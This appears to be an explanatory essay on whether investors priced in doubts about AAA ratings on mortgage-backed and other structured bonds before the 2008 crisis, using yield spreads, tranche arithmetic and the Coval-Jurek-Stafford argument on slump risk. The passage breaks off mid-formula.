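# Did bond investors discount structured-finance credit ratings before 2008?

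## What did a AAA rating on a mortgage bond mean, and what can a yield reveal about belief in it?

A mortgage-backed security (MBS) is a bond that pays its holders out of the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. For decades, most American MBS were guaranteed by a government agency or by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies chartered by Congress, so buyers had little reason to care whether a given homeowner kept up the payments. The bonds at the centre of the 2007–2009 financial crisis had no such guarantee. Banks backed them with loans outside the guaranteed system, many of them made to people with poor credit records ("subprime" borrowers) or without proof of income. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) reports that sales of these bonds passed $1 trillion in 2005 and overtook sales of guaranteed MBS.

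Moody's, S&P and Fitch publish opinions on how likely a bond is to repay, and AAA is their highest rating. Ratings made mortgage bonds saleable, and most of the money raised against risky mortgages came from AAA bonds. Structured finance pools assets such as mortgages and divides their cash flows among classes of bonds called tranches. After house prices fell, Moody's downgraded 36,346 of these tranches in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010). These ratings were wrong, but buyers may or may not have believed them when they bought. The best evidence of their belief is the yields they accepted.

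### Who bears the losses

Take $100 million of home loans and sell three tranches against them: $80 million of AAA, $10 million of BBB (the lowest letter that still counts as investment grade) and $10 million of B, a speculative grade. The holders of the B tranche bear every loss until they have nothing left. The BBB holders come next, and the AAA holders pay only after that. If the pool loses *L*, and bonds worth *S* rank below a tranche of size *W*, that tranche loses

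$$\min(\max(L-S,\,0),\,W).$$

| Loss on the pool | B tranche ($10m) | BBB tranche ($10m) | AAA tranche ($80m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | loses $5m, half | nothing | nothing |
| 15% | loses all $10m | loses $5m, half | nothing |
| 25% | loses all $10m | loses all $10m | loses $5m, about 6% |

A tranche's subordination is the share of the deal that ranks below it, which in this example is 20% for the AAA bonds, 10% for the BBB and none for the B. Because a lender who forecloses gets part of the money back, a 20% cushion can absorb defaults on more than 20% of the pool. In mid-2007 UBS analysts were assuming that a subprime loan in default would lose 37% of its balance. At that rate, 54% of the pool (20 ÷ 0.37) would have to default before the AAA holders lost any money. It is therefore possible in principle to make very safe bonds out of bad loans.

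Real deals had more layers. Ashcraft and Schuermann describe one from 2006, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, in which Goldman Sachs sold bonds backed by $881 million of loans from the subprime lender New Century. Five AAA tranches made up 79% of the deal. The 20.65% beneath them consisted of eleven thinner tranches rated from AA+ down to BB and, at the bottom, an unrated 1.4% slice. The tranche rated plain BBB was 1.25% of the deal and had 3.9% below it, so a pool loss of 5.15% would have wiped it out. The deal also had a protection missing from the three-tranche example. The homeowners paid 8.30% interest on average, while the bonds, the loan collectors and a hedging contract together cost 6.19%. The difference, about 2.1% a year, went to cover losses before any bondholder lost principal.

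### What the agencies claimed to measure

To rate such a deal, an agency worked backwards. It estimated how likely each possible level of loss on the pool was, then looked for the cushion *C* thick enough that losses would exceed it only as often as the target grade allowed:

$$\Pr(L > C) = p_{\text{AAA}}.$$

A AAA rating allowed only a tiny probability of default. In Moody's own records, about 8 in 10,000 AAA companies defaulted over five years (7.8 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point).

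The agencies differed in what they rated. S&P rated the probability of default, meaning the chance that holders miss any payment. Moody's rated something nearer to expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lost in a default. Fitch is usually grouped with S&P, although Ashcraft and Schuermann note that it counted some recovery when it rated structured products. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of default, and one would then lose a tenth of its value and the other all of it. They deserve the same grade on S&P's definition, but on Moody's their expected losses are 0.1% and 1%. This matters for mortgage tranches in particular, because the same dollar loss takes a larger share of a narrow tranche than of a wide one. In the $100 million example, one percentage point of loss beyond a tranche's cushion costs BBB holders a tenth of their money and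 AAA holders an eightieth.

Whatever each rating agency measured, its grades were supposed to mean the same thing for every kind of bond. S&P wrote in 2007 that its ratings were "a uniform measure of credit quality globally and across all types of debt instruments", and that a AAA company and a AAA securitisation should be equally sound.

*Triple-A Failure* (Lowenstein 2008, New York Times Magazine) describes how Moody's rated bonds backed by a pool of 2,393 subprime mortgages worth $430 million from the spring of 2006. The analyst had a single day to process the credit data and never saw the loan files, and 43% of the borrowers had given no written proof of income. Moody's model assumed that house prices would keep rising and forecast losses of 4.9%. The deal passed because even the lowest-rated bonds were protected against losses of up to 7.25%. Six months later, 6% of the mortgages were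 seriously delinquent, when more than 1% is rare at that age.

### Who paid for the rating, and how common AAA became

John Moody sold his first ratings to investors by subscription. Since the early 1970s the agencies have charged issuers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann, S&P charged up to 12 basis points of the amount issued to rate structured finance, compared with at most about 4 for a corporate bond. On a deal the size of New Century's, 12 basis points is about $1 million. By 2006 structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's revenue and corporate bonds 32% (Pagano and Volpin 2009, *Credit Ratings Failures*).

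Lowenstein writes that the bank paid only if the agency delivered the rating it wanted, and that if they disagreed, the bank could adjust the deal or try a competitor. Seeking ratings from several agencies and publishing only the favourable ones is called ratings shopping. The agencies replied that they did not reward analysts for approving deals, and by the spring of 2008 nobody had produced an email or memo showing that they were lying. But these practices were not secret, so any professional buyer in 2005 could have known who paid for the rating and had a reason to discount it.

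Banks could also run an agency's model themselves and adjust a deal until it just qualified for the rating they wanted. Pagano and Volpin infer that tranches would cluster at the weak end of each grade. A buyer who understood this could reasonably demand a higher yield on a AAA tranche than on a AAA company's bond without thinking the agency had made a mistake.

Most MBS were rated AAA. Adelino's MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress* (2010), covers roughly 80% of the American MBS issued without a guarantee between 2003 and 2007. About 90% of the rated bonds by value were AAA. The thesis leaves out unrated slices, so the AAA share of whole deals was a little lower. In subprime deals like New Century's, the share was nearer 80%. Pools of stronger borrowers raised the overall figure because they needed far less subordination. For one sample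 pool, with good credit scores and loans averaging 67% of the value of the house, Moody's asked for cover of only 3.17%.

Very few companies had a AAA rating. Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, wrote in 2009, as quoted by Pagano and Volpin, that in January 2008 the world had 12 AAA companies and 64,000 AAA structured instruments. His figures raise the suspicion that the rating had been devalued. They also show why the two groups are hard to compare, since a dozen companies are a small benchmark for a trillion-dollar market.

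### From a price to a belief

A bond's yield is the annual return its buyer earns if every promised payment arrives. The promised payments are fixed, so a lower price means a higher yield. If a bond promises $105 in a year and safe investments return 5%, a buyer who is certain of the money will pay $100. A buyer who thinks there is a 1% chance of getting nothing, and who cares only about the average outcome, will pay 0.99 × 105 ÷ 1.05, or $99. At that price the promised return is 6.06%, and the extra 106 basis points compensate the buyer for the chance of default. As a rule of thumb, such a buyer wants an extra yield equal to the yearly probability of default times the share lost in default, which is the expected loss that Moody's set out to rate.

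Buyers also want to be paid for other things. Moody's five-year record for AAA companies implies an expected loss below 2 basis points a year, even if investors recovered nothing after a default, so almost any extra yield that an AAA bond pays over a Treasury bond has some other explanation. The bond may be hard to resell, its principal may be repaid early when rates are low, or its losses may come when the whole economy is doing badly and they hurt more (systematic risk). Buyers may also not believe the rating, and only the extra yield they demand for that reason is a discount on it. Most of the dispute in the research literature is over how to separate that discount from the rest of the extra yield.

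Researchers use the yield spread, which is a bond's yield minus that of a benchmark such as a US Treasury bond of similar life. A company's bond has a stated life. A mortgage bond may have a legal life of 30 years, but its homeowners may sell or refinance long before then. The usual measure is therefore the weighted average life, the average time until holders get their principal back, weighted by the amount of each repayment. If half the principal is due after one year and half after five, the weighted average life is three years. Some of the most senior AAA tranches had a weighted average life of a year or less and a legal life of up to 30 years. Issuers supplied the weighted average life based on their own repayment forecasts, and Adelino calls it the best approximation available.

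About half the bonds in his data paid a floating rate, nearly always one-month LIBOR (the rate at which large banks in London lent to one another) plus a fixed margin. He converted these to fixed-rate equivalents to compare them with fixed-rate bonds. For example, a hypothetical tranche with a three-year life might pay LIBOR plus 50 basis points when the three-year swap rate is 5.40% and the three-year Treasury yield is 4.90%. The swap rate is the fixed rate that a bank will pay for three years in exchange for LIBOR, so the tranche is worth about the same as one with a fixed coupon of 5.40% + 0.50% = 5.90%. Its spread over the Treasury yield is therefore 1.00%, or 100 basis points.

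The same bond pays 50 basis points over one benchmark and 100 over the other, and the difference has nothing to do with mortgages. Comparing a spread over LIBOR in one study with a spread over Treasuries in another can therefore make a discount seem to appear or disappear. The conversion also assumes that the margin would be the same if the bond were tied to a different maturity of LIBOR.

Adelino also had to assume that the bonds sold at par, that is, at face value, because he had no issue prices and used the coupon as the yield. He has decent grounds for this. Banks adjusted the coupon before a sale until orders roughly matched supply, and JP Morgan market reports from July 2008 put the overwhelming majority of issues within 1% of face value. But a three-year bond with a 5.5% coupon that sells at 99 yields about 37 basis points more than its coupon, which is a large error beside a margin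 of 50 basis points. Such errors make any link between yields and later trouble harder to detect, and Adelino concedes that this is a particular worry for the AAA tranches.

### The claim that buyers looked only at the letter

In the popular account after the crash, no investors had doubted the ratings. Lowenstein wrote that investors had not judged the quality of the mortgages themselves: "They relied on a credit rating." The economist Alan Blinder had said in September 2007 that investors put too much faith in the agencies. Kanjorski (2009), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Paul E. Kanjorski*, called the agencies' assessments of mortgage deals "outrageously optimistic" at a House hearing on 19 May 2009. At the same hearing, Representative Hensarling said that many investors, "due to legal imperatives or practical necessity", had relied exclusively on ratings and done no careful checking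 of their own (quoted in Adelino). Pagano and Volpin offer an economic reason for this reliance. Data on individual loans existed, but a subscription cost over $1 million a year and the data took skill to use. Few buyers saw the point of paying to repeat what the agencies were supposed to be doing for free.

Adelino cites Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as having told investors in 2005 not to rely solely on the rating agencies. The warning in Greenspan's speech, *Risk Transfer and Financial Stability* (2005), is narrower. He was passing on advice from the Joint Forum, a group of financial supervisors, to buyers of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), deals whose pools consist of other bonds or debts. According to the Joint Forum's study, a single rating could not capture every dimension of the risk in something so complex. But Greenspan also reported that the insurers,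 funds and other non-banks taking on such risks seemed largely aware of them.

Gregory Smith, testifying to the House Financial Services Committee on behalf of Colorado PERA, a pension fund for public employees, said that most institutional investors do not rely exclusively on ratings because doing so would breach their duty to their beneficiaries. A fund with that legal duty would be unlikely to say otherwise. Lowenstein's own article has better evidence that some investors doubted the ratings. James Kragenbring, a money manager at Advantus Capital Management, was complaining to the agencies in 2005 that their ratings were too generous, and John Paulson's hedge fund bet against mortgage debt. These anecdotes can't establish whether enough buyers had doubts to move prices.

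Yields can partly reveal whether investors believed a AAA rating, provided it is clear what "investors discounted the ratings" means. People use the phrase for three different claims, and the evidence can be good for one and poor for another.

Discounting the ratings can mean that AAA mortgage tranches as a class yielded more than AAA corporate bonds. A test would compare average spreads over the same benchmark for bonds of similar life. Ashcraft and Schuermann thought that the higher yield on structured products should have been "a clue to the potential of higher risk". But buyers who never opened a prospectus could have produced the same gap by adding 20 basis points to every mortgage bond, out of general wariness or because such bonds were harder to sell.

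A stronger claim is that tranches with the same rating paid different yields according to their risk. The test compares two AAA mortgage tranches with the same life to see whether the one with weaker borrowers or less subordination paid more. If it did, some investors were considering more than the rating, though they may have focused on the wrong risks or priced them incorrectly.

The most demanding claim is that those differences predicted failure. The usual test estimates something like

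$$\Pr(\text{downgrade}_i) = F(\alpha_{\text{rating}} + \beta\,\text{spread}_i + \gamma x_i),$$

where *F* turns the sum into a probability, *α* is a separate constant for each rating and *x* stands for other features such as the type of bond and the quarter of issue. The constants soak up everything that the rating conveyed. If *β* is still above zero, buyers had priced in something true about the bonds that the rating left out.

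Even that would not prove distrust, as Adelino recognises. Ratings sort a continuous range of risk into a few categories, so even an agency that used all the available information would give the same rating to safer and riskier bonds. A buyer could agree that two tranches both deserved AAA, pay less for the riskier one, and turn out to be right.

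## Did AAA mortgage tranches pay more than AAA corporate bonds?

Structured-finance bonds generally paid more than company bonds with the same rating. Ashcraft (2005), in *How does tranching create economic value?*, compared the two using JP Morgan's market sheet for 22 October 2004. Mortgage bonds, including the mostly subprime "home equity" bonds, paid significantly more than company bonds of the same rating, and so did CDO tranches. AAA CDO tranches always paid spreads of more than 30 basis points, while his model, which priced only expected losses, implied less than 1. The paper is a preliminary draft. Its quotes all come from one bank's sheet on one date, so differences in timing or source can't explain the gap.

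Hu and Cantor (2007), in *The Relationship Between Issuance Spreads and Credit Performance of Structured Finance Securities*, also found that investment-grade structured tranches from 1998 to 2004 generally had wider spreads than similarly rated corporate bonds. Moody's, which published the study, had no obvious reason to favor that result. Firla-Cuchra (2005), in *Explaining Launch Spreads on Structured Bonds*, reports the same for AAA bonds in Europe, but warns that spread levels are hard to compare because the agencies rated companies and structured deals so differently.

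The size of the gap is harder to establish. Mortgage bonds had no organised secondary market, and Adelino says reliable prices for them are very hard, if not impossible, to find. The Committee on the Global Financial System's *The role of ratings in structured finance* (2005) reported that there was no comprehensive, uniform source of data even on the size of the market. Most of the evidence therefore comes from yields on the day the bonds were first sold.

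The American mortgage figure in the table below is Adelino's average for AAA tranches. The corporate bond figure comes from a page of market data, *Aaa-10Y Treasury Spread in 2006*. Three European figures come from Firla-Cuchra, who used a JP Morgan database of 5,161 tranches, about 86% of which had floating rates. His interviews suggested that the published spread reflected the price buyers paid in over 95% of cases. The British figure comes from a trade magazine article, IFR's *The road to credibility*, and describes deals by HBOS (a large mortgage bank) and its peers.

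| Bonds rated AAA | Period | Benchmark | Spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage tranches, all kinds | 2003–2007 | Treasury bond of similar life | 122 |
| US companies | 2006 | Ten-year Treasury bond | 71 to 90 |
| European residential MBS | 1987–2003 | Mostly LIBOR or its euro counterpart | 28 |
| European commercial-mortgage bonds | 1987–2003 | Mostly LIBOR or its euro counterpart | 52 |
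| European CDOs | 1987–2003 | Mostly LIBOR or its euro counterpart | 45 |
| UK prime MBS | At launch, before the crisis | Three-month LIBOR | About 10 |
| US subprime MBS, prime MBS, commercial-mortgage bonds and CDOs, each by year | 2003 to mid-2007 | None | No figure in these sources |

Adelino gives average yearly spreads over Treasuries for American mortgage tranches: 197 basis points in 2003, 168 in 2004, 134 in 2005, 119 in 2006 and 137 in 2007. But these averages cover every rating and give a small BBB tranche the same weight as a large AAA one. By number, almost half of the tranches in his sample were rated below AAA.

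Subtracting the company row from the first row gives a gap of 32 to 51 basis points, but that is not a like-for-like comparison.

### LIBOR, Treasuries and the life of the bond

The three-year tranche in the earlier example paid 50 basis points over LIBOR and 100 over Treasuries. The 50-point difference is called the swap spread. If the swap spread was about the same in Europe, the mortgage tranches at 28 over LIBOR paid about 78 over government bonds, in the middle of the range for American AAA companies in 2006. Without this adjustment, the figures in the table make the tranches appear to have paid about 50 basis points less than the companies.

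Firla-Cuchra chose not to convert his spreads to a Treasury basis because doing so would add a market-wide component to every tranche's price. That is sensible for comparing tranches with each other, but comparing his spreads with a Treasury-based series requires an assumption about swap spreads.

The benchmark's maturity also has to match the tranche's expected life. Hu and Cantor measured every fixed-rate tranche against the five-year swap rate, whatever its expected life. Suppose the two-year swap rate is 3.6%, the five-year rate is 4.4%, and a tranche with an expected life of two years pays 4.0%. Its true spread is 40 basis points, but measured against the five-year rate it is minus 40. When long rates are above short ones, as they usually are, this method understates the spread on short tranches and overstates it on tranches that last more than five years. Hu and Cantor believed that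 better benchmarks would not change their conclusions. They may well be right about the direction of the gap, but an error of that size makes any precise estimate of it from their method doubtful.

A bond's life also affects how much extra yield its buyers want. In Firla-Cuchra's data, AAA tranches paid average spreads of 28.5 basis points if their expected life was under five years, 41 if it was five to ten years, and 78 if it was more than fifteen. The company series in the table almost certainly uses a Moody's index of corporate bonds with decades to run, while mortgage tranches typically last a few years. The corporate spread therefore probably includes some extra yield for length that the mortgage spread does not, which would make the mortgage premium look smaller than it was in the raw comparison.

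### The homeowner's right to repay

Early repayment distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. American homeowners with fixed-rate loans can usually refinance when interest rates fall, so the bondholder gets the principal back just when it can earn less elsewhere. When rates rise, homeowners keep their cheap loans and the bondholder earns a low coupon for longer.

A mortgage bond may have to pay more than an ordinary company bond even if no borrower ever misses a payment, because homeowners can refinance when rates fall. Suppose both bonds cost $100, pay 6% and should last four years, and there is a one-in-four chance that rates fall to 5% after a year and every homeowner refinances. The company bond would then be worth about $102.72, because it would still pay 6% for three more years, while the mortgage bondholder would get back $100. A one-in-four chance of missing out on $2.72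 costs 68 cents on average, so the mortgage bondholder needs a little over 20 basis points more a year over the bond's expected life to make up for it.

This simple example shows that compensation for the risk of early repayment can easily be as large as the premium in dispute. Floating-rate bonds largely avoid the problem, because their coupons fall with market rates and a holder who is repaid early can reinvest on similar terms. The European data are useful here because over 95% of the residential MBS in Firla-Cuchra's sample had floating rates. Most of the underlying European loans also had variable rates or penalties for early repayment, so refinancing responded much less to interest rates than in the United States.

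### Why AAA tranches seemed to pay more than AA ones

Adelino's American averages illustrate how ignoring these features can distort a comparison. AAA tranches paid an average of 122 basis points over Treasuries and AA tranches paid 113, which, taken literally, would mean that buyers demanded a higher spread for the safer bonds. AAA spreads also varied more, with a standard deviation of 76 basis points against 46 for AA.

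By the counts in Adelino's appendix, about 39% of AAA tranches had a floating rate, against 64% of all lower-rated tranches. AAA tranches therefore exposed their holders to early repayment more often. Banks also divided that risk among the AAA tranches. A "planned amortisation" tranche gets its principal back on a schedule, and a "support" tranche absorbs the unexpected changes in repayment that would upset the schedule. The appendix lists 1,514 planned and 1,087 support tranches rated AAA, but only 27 and 10 among all the lower ratings. Investors can reasonably require quite different yields on two such tranches even when both are equally safe from default.

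AAA tranches can have a higher average spread than AA tranches, even if AA pays more for both floating-rate and fixed-rate tranches, when fewer of the AAA tranches are floaters. Suppose AAA floaters paid 70 basis points and AA floaters 85, while fixed-rate AAA tranches paid 155 and fixed-rate AA tranches 170. If 39% of AAA tranches and 64% of AA tranches were floaters, the average spread would be 122 basis points for AAA and 116 for AA. These spreads are invented, but the floater shares are Adelino's, with 64% being the share among all ratings below AAA.

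To deal with this, he regressed each tranche's spread on its rating and on indicators for 24 types of security. AAA tranches then paid the least, as one would expect. AA tranches paid 15 basis points more than AAA, or 17 when he also controlled for the quarter of issue and 18 when he added the weighted average life. Single-A tranches paid 47 or 48 basis points more than AAA, and BBB tranches about 130 more.

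The adjusted figures of 15 to 18 basis points are rough estimates because some of the type labels nearly identify the rating. The "mezzanine" label covered 19,306 lower-rated tranches and 91 AAA ones, while "super senior" covered 5,298 AAA tranches and 8 lower-rated ones. The regression has to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the type using the labels that AAA and lower-rated tranches share.

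The regression also left about half of the variation unexplained. Ratings and types together explained 39.5%, adding the date of issue raised this to 48.2%, and adding the life of the bond raised it only to 49.0%. Any effect of buyers' views on particular pools of loans must be in the unexplained half, along with the errors from using coupons in place of yields.

Adding controls changed the result for AA tranches from paying 9 basis points less than AAA tranches to paying 15 to 18 more, a difference of about 25. The comparison between mortgage tranches and corporate bonds can't be adjusted in a similar way, because companies do not issue support tranches. An unadjusted gap of 25 basis points between the two markets could therefore come entirely from the kinds of bond in the sample.

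Firla-Cuchra's European figures support this explanation. The repayment problem is mostly absent there, and AA residential tranches paid an unadjusted average of 53 basis points, compared with 28 for AAA ones. Adelino could find this ordering only by regression.

### The shortage of AAA companies

The corporate benchmark is also weak because so few companies are rated AAA. Firla-Cuchra cites earlier Moody's figures in which 33.2% of structured-finance securities had a AAA rating, compared with 1.5% of corporate bonds. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) puts the corporate share at 1%. With about a dozen AAA companies in the world, one company's troubles can move the benchmark. If one of twelve equally weighted companies pays 60 basis points more, the average rises by 5. Scarcity may also push corporate yields down, because an investor who wants AAA bonds but no mortgages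 has few issuers to choose from. In that case, AAA corporate bonds would look expensive next to AAA mortgage bonds even if buyers fully trusted the mortgage ratings.

The benchmark also moved over time. The AAA company spread fell from 89 basis points at the start of 2006 to 75 at the end. It had fallen by 27.5% during 2005, which implies a starting point of about 120. Comparing mortgage bonds from one year with company bonds from another can therefore skew the result by tens of basis points. Hu and Cantor found that spreads in the two markets tended to move together, so part of the fall in mortgage spreads up to 2006 was probably due to a fall across the bond market, regardless of any change in loan quality.

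### The gap by product

*ABS, MBS and CDO Compared*, a study of what determines spreads on new issues, found that the same pricing factors affected spreads differently for mortgage bonds, CDOs and bonds backed by other assets. A single premium for all structured finance would therefore hide important differences between these types of bonds.

There is little sign that prime mortgage bonds in Europe paid a premium, and buyers there do not seem to have considered AAA mortgages especially risky. The British deals launched at about 10 basis points over LIBOR, or roughly 60 over government bonds if the swap spread was 50, which is less than American AAA companies paid at any point in 2006. The residential tranches in Firla-Cuchra's data paid 28 basis points, about the same as AAA bonds backed by car loans (28.5) and slightly more than those backed by credit-card debts (22).

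American mortgage tranches paid more than corporate bonds, and the gap can be roughly estimated for 2006, the one year with a matching corporate figure. Adelino's yearly averages, weighted by the number of tranches, come to about 144 basis points for 2003 to 2007, and the 2006 average of 119 is 17% lower. If AAA spreads in 2006 were also 17% below their average of 122 for the whole period, they were about 100. The corporate bonds paid 71 to 90, which leaves a gap of 10 to 30 basis points. This assumes that the mix of tranches stayed much the same, which is uncertain. Compensation for the risk of early repayment could account for the whole gap, but the corporate bonds had longer maturities, so the true premium could also be larger. Ashcraft's 2004 sheet is better evidence that American mortgage bonds paid more than corporate bonds. The 2006 estimate mainly suggests that the difference for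 AAA tranches was a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

The premium on CDOs is harder to explain because borrowers in a CDO's pool typically have no option to repay early, according to Firla-Cuchra, so investors don't need the compensation for early repayment that they get on mortgage tranches. AAA CDO tranches in Europe still paid 45 basis points over LIBOR, 18 more than residential mortgage tranches with the same rating. Some of the difference may be compensation for longer life. If most of the CDOs lasted five to ten years and most of the mortgage tranches less than five, the difference in average spreads between those two ranges would account for about 12 of the 18 basis points. Commercial-mortgage bonds paid 52 basis points over LIBOR, which may also be partly for longer life.

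Comparing the European CDOs with American corporate bonds requires the swap spread again. With a swap spread of 50 basis points, the corporate bonds' 71 to 90 over Treasuries becomes 21 to 40 over LIBOR, so the CDOs paid perhaps 5 to 25 more. The two figures come from different years and continents, and the range would mean little without Ashcraft's same-day comparison, which found a difference in the same direction. A CDO premium also doesn't show that buyers doubted the agencies, because they could have wanted more yield for bonds that could be hard to resell and whose losses would come in a bad economy. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) calculates that even a fair spread on a CDO tranche was much higher than on a corporate bond of similar rating.

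## How much of the extra yield was payment for doubting the rating?

Early repayment alone could explain the whole yield gap of roughly 10 to 30 basis points in 2006, so even a buyer who fully trusted the AAA rating could have demanded the extra yield. The other possible reasons besides doubt about the rating are poor liquidity, the effort of understanding a tranche and, most importantly, the risk of losses in a slump.

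### Hard to sell and hard to read

Suppose a fund expects to sell a tranche after two years and lose half a percent of its value to the dealer. That costs 25 basis points a year, which the fund will want the yield to cover even if it is certain that every homeowner will pay. An insurer that plans to hold the same tranche to maturity has no such cost. The liquidity premium therefore depends on which kind of buyer the issuer needs in order to sell the last bond, which can't be determined from the yield alone.

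Credit default swaps, which insure bonds against default, offer a partial test. The seller collects a yearly fee and covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Because the seller doesn't have to raise the money to buy the bond, the fee reflects default risk more directly than the bond's yield does. Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012), in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*, report that before the crisis it cost 2 basis points a year to insure the safest layer of AAA commercial-mortgage bonds through an index of such swaps. In Firla-Cuchra's European data, AAA commercial-mortgage bonds paid 52 basis points over LIBOR. These figures come from different years and markets, and the insured layer was safer than an ordinary AAA tranche, so the difference of 50 basis points doesn't measure illiquidity. It does suggest that much of the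 extra yield on such bonds had to do with owning and financing them, and little to do with default.

Poor liquidity did not always add much to the yield. The British prime mortgage bonds that launched at about 10 basis points over LIBOR also lacked an organised secondary market, so their buyers can't have demanded much more than 10 basis points for poor liquidity.

It is harder to tell whether extra yield for complexity was payment for doubting the rating. The loan-level data that Pagano and Volpin describe cost over $1 million a year. That is 100 basis points for an investor with $100 million of tranches but 2 for one with $5 billion, so if large buyers set the price, the cost of analysis should add little to the yield. A buyer who trusts the rating doesn't need to check the borrowers, only to study what the rating leaves out, chiefly when the principal will be repaid. Extra yield that pays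 for checking the borrowers is therefore payment for doubt, but a yield spread doesn't show how much pays for that and how much for the other analysis.

The two main studies discussed below measure these effects in a corporate market rather than in mortgage bonds. Trading in that market was easy and prices were visible, which makes it a good setting for isolating the third explanation, systematic risk.

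### Two bonds with the same rating and different fair prices

Ratings don't account for the state of the economy when a loss occurs. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) based their argument in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* on this omission. A dollar is worth more to most investors when their other investments have collapsed and their jobs are at risk, so they will pay more for a bond that still pays out at such a time.

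For example, suppose interest rates are zero and there is a 10% chance of a slump next year. Suppose also that investors will pay 28 cents today for a dollar that arrives only if there is a slump, and 72 cents for a dollar that arrives only if there isn't. Buying both costs a dollar and guarantees a dollar. Per unit of probability, a dollar in a slump costs 2.8 (0.28 ÷ 0.10) and a dollar in ordinary times costs 0.8 (0.72 ÷ 0.90).

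Suppose two bonds each promise $100 in a year and have a 1% chance of losing half of it. The first has the same 1% chance of failing whatever the economy does. The second fails only in a slump, when its chance of failing is 10%. If the chance of a slump is also 10%, the second bond's overall chance of failing is 1%.

| | Fails at random | Fails only in slumps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 1% | 1% |
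| Average loss | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Chance of default in a slump | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of default otherwise | 1% | 0 |
| Deduction from the price | 1% × $50 × (0.28 + 0.72) = $0.50 | 10% × $50 × 0.28 = $1.40 |
| Price | $99.50 | $98.60 |
| Spread, basis points | 50 | 142 |

The two bonds match on both S&P's and Moody's measures, so each agency would rightly give them the same grade. The second bond must still pay 92 basis points more, and none of that extra yield is payment for doubting the rating.

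The price of slump money in this example is invented, but not unreasonably high. In the table, the spread equals the expected loss for the bond that fails at random and is 2.8 times the expected loss for the other. Coval and colleagues estimated that the spread averaged 2.9 times the expected loss for an index of debts owed by large American companies.

AAA bonds default much less often than 1% of the time, so the example can't be carried straight over to them. In a June 2007 draft, Coval and colleagues gave a formula for the lowest price that a bond with a given chance of default could fairly have. It is the price of a bond that fails only when the stock market has its very worst outcomes:

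$$P = e^{-rT}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-p) - S\sqrt{T}\right).$$

*p* is the probability of default over *T* years, *r* is the safe interest rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *S* is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return on shares in excess of the safe rate, divided by their volatility. If *p* is 1%, *T* is five years, *r* is 5% and *S* is 0.33, a bond that promises a dollar is worth 73.51 cents. A bond that fails at random with the same probability is worth 77.10 cents. These prices imply yearly spreads of about 115 and 20 basis points.

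If Moody's five-year default rate for AAA companies, 0.078%, replaces the 1%, the formula gives a spread of about 15 basis points a year for a bond that fails only in a crash, and less than 2 for one that fails at random. A buyer who fully trusted the AAA record could therefore fairly have asked for an extra 13 or 14 basis points for the crash risk. The formula assumes that stock returns follow a bell curve, which makes crashes rare. Options investors pay more for protection against crashes than that assumption implies, so the fair figure could well be higher.

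### Why senior tranches fail in slumps

A company can fail because of fraud or a bad product even when the economy is booming, but a senior tranche on a large pool can hardly fail that way, because the misfortunes of individual borrowers average out.

Suppose that each borrower has a 5% chance of default in ordinary times and a 25% chance in a slump, and that a tranche loses money if more than 20% of the borrowers default. With only ten loans, the tranche loses money if three or more default. That happens 1.2% of the time in ordinary times and 47% of the time in a slump, so the outcome depends partly on luck in both cases. With 1,000 loans, the share of defaults will be close to 5% in ordinary times and 25% in a slump, so the tranche almost never loses money in ordinary times and almost always does in a slump.

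The overall chance of a loss also changes when the pool grows, from about 6% to 10% in this example if slumps come one time in ten, so an issuer would adjust the cushion to keep the rating the same. Coval and colleagues proved that if the chance of default stays fixed, the fair price of an all-or-nothing tranche falls as the issuer adds bonds to the pool, because each addition moves some of the tranche's failures from good times to bad ones. As the pool grows without limit, the tranche becomes a bet that the economy will not fall below a certain point, which is the cheapest security an issuer can supply with a given rating.

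If some investors pay the same price for every AAA bond, the issuer has an incentive to sell them the AAA bond with the lowest fair price, and pooling followed by tranching is a very good way to make one. This works even if no one inflates a rating. In the June 2007 example, the profit on a bond with a 1% chance of default would be as much as 4.66% of its price.

Mortgage pools fit the description well. Lowenstein's example contained 2,393 loans, so one homeowner's divorce or illness would barely affect the pool, but a national fall in house prices would affect nearly all the loans. A CDO that bought tranches from many such pools repeated the process with bonds whose losses were already concentrated in bad economic times.

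### Using stock options to price a tranche

To see whether real tranches paid enough for this risk, Coval and colleagues needed the cost of a dollar in each state of the economy. They used the level of the S&P 500, an index of large American shares, to define the state, and took the cost from options on that index. A call option pays the amount by which the index exceeds a fixed level, the strike, on a given date. Buy one call with a strike of 900, sell two at 1,000 and buy one at 1,100, and the package pays something only if the index ends between 900 and 1,100. Its cost is what the market charges for money in that range. With strikes very close together, the cost of a dollar at the level *K* is the second derivative of the call price *C*:

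$$q(K)=\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial K^2}.$$

Citigroup supplied daily quotes for five-year options at 13 strikes, from 70% to 130% of the futures price. Senior tranches are mostly exposed to market levels well below 70%, so the researchers had to extend the curve to strikes for which they had no five-year quotes.

They also needed the tranche's losses at each level of the index. The tranches came from the CDX index, a basket of credit default swaps on 125 American companies with investment-grade debt. The tranche that covers losses from 7% to 10% is untouched until the basket has lost 7%. If creditors recover 40% of what a failed company owes, each failure costs the basket 0.48%, so it takes 15 failures to reach that tranche.

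In their model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts after five years. The assets move partly with the stock market and partly for reasons of the company's own. If the market ends at *m* (the logarithm of its level relative to the futures price), the chance of default is

$$p(m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(D/A)-rT-\beta m}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

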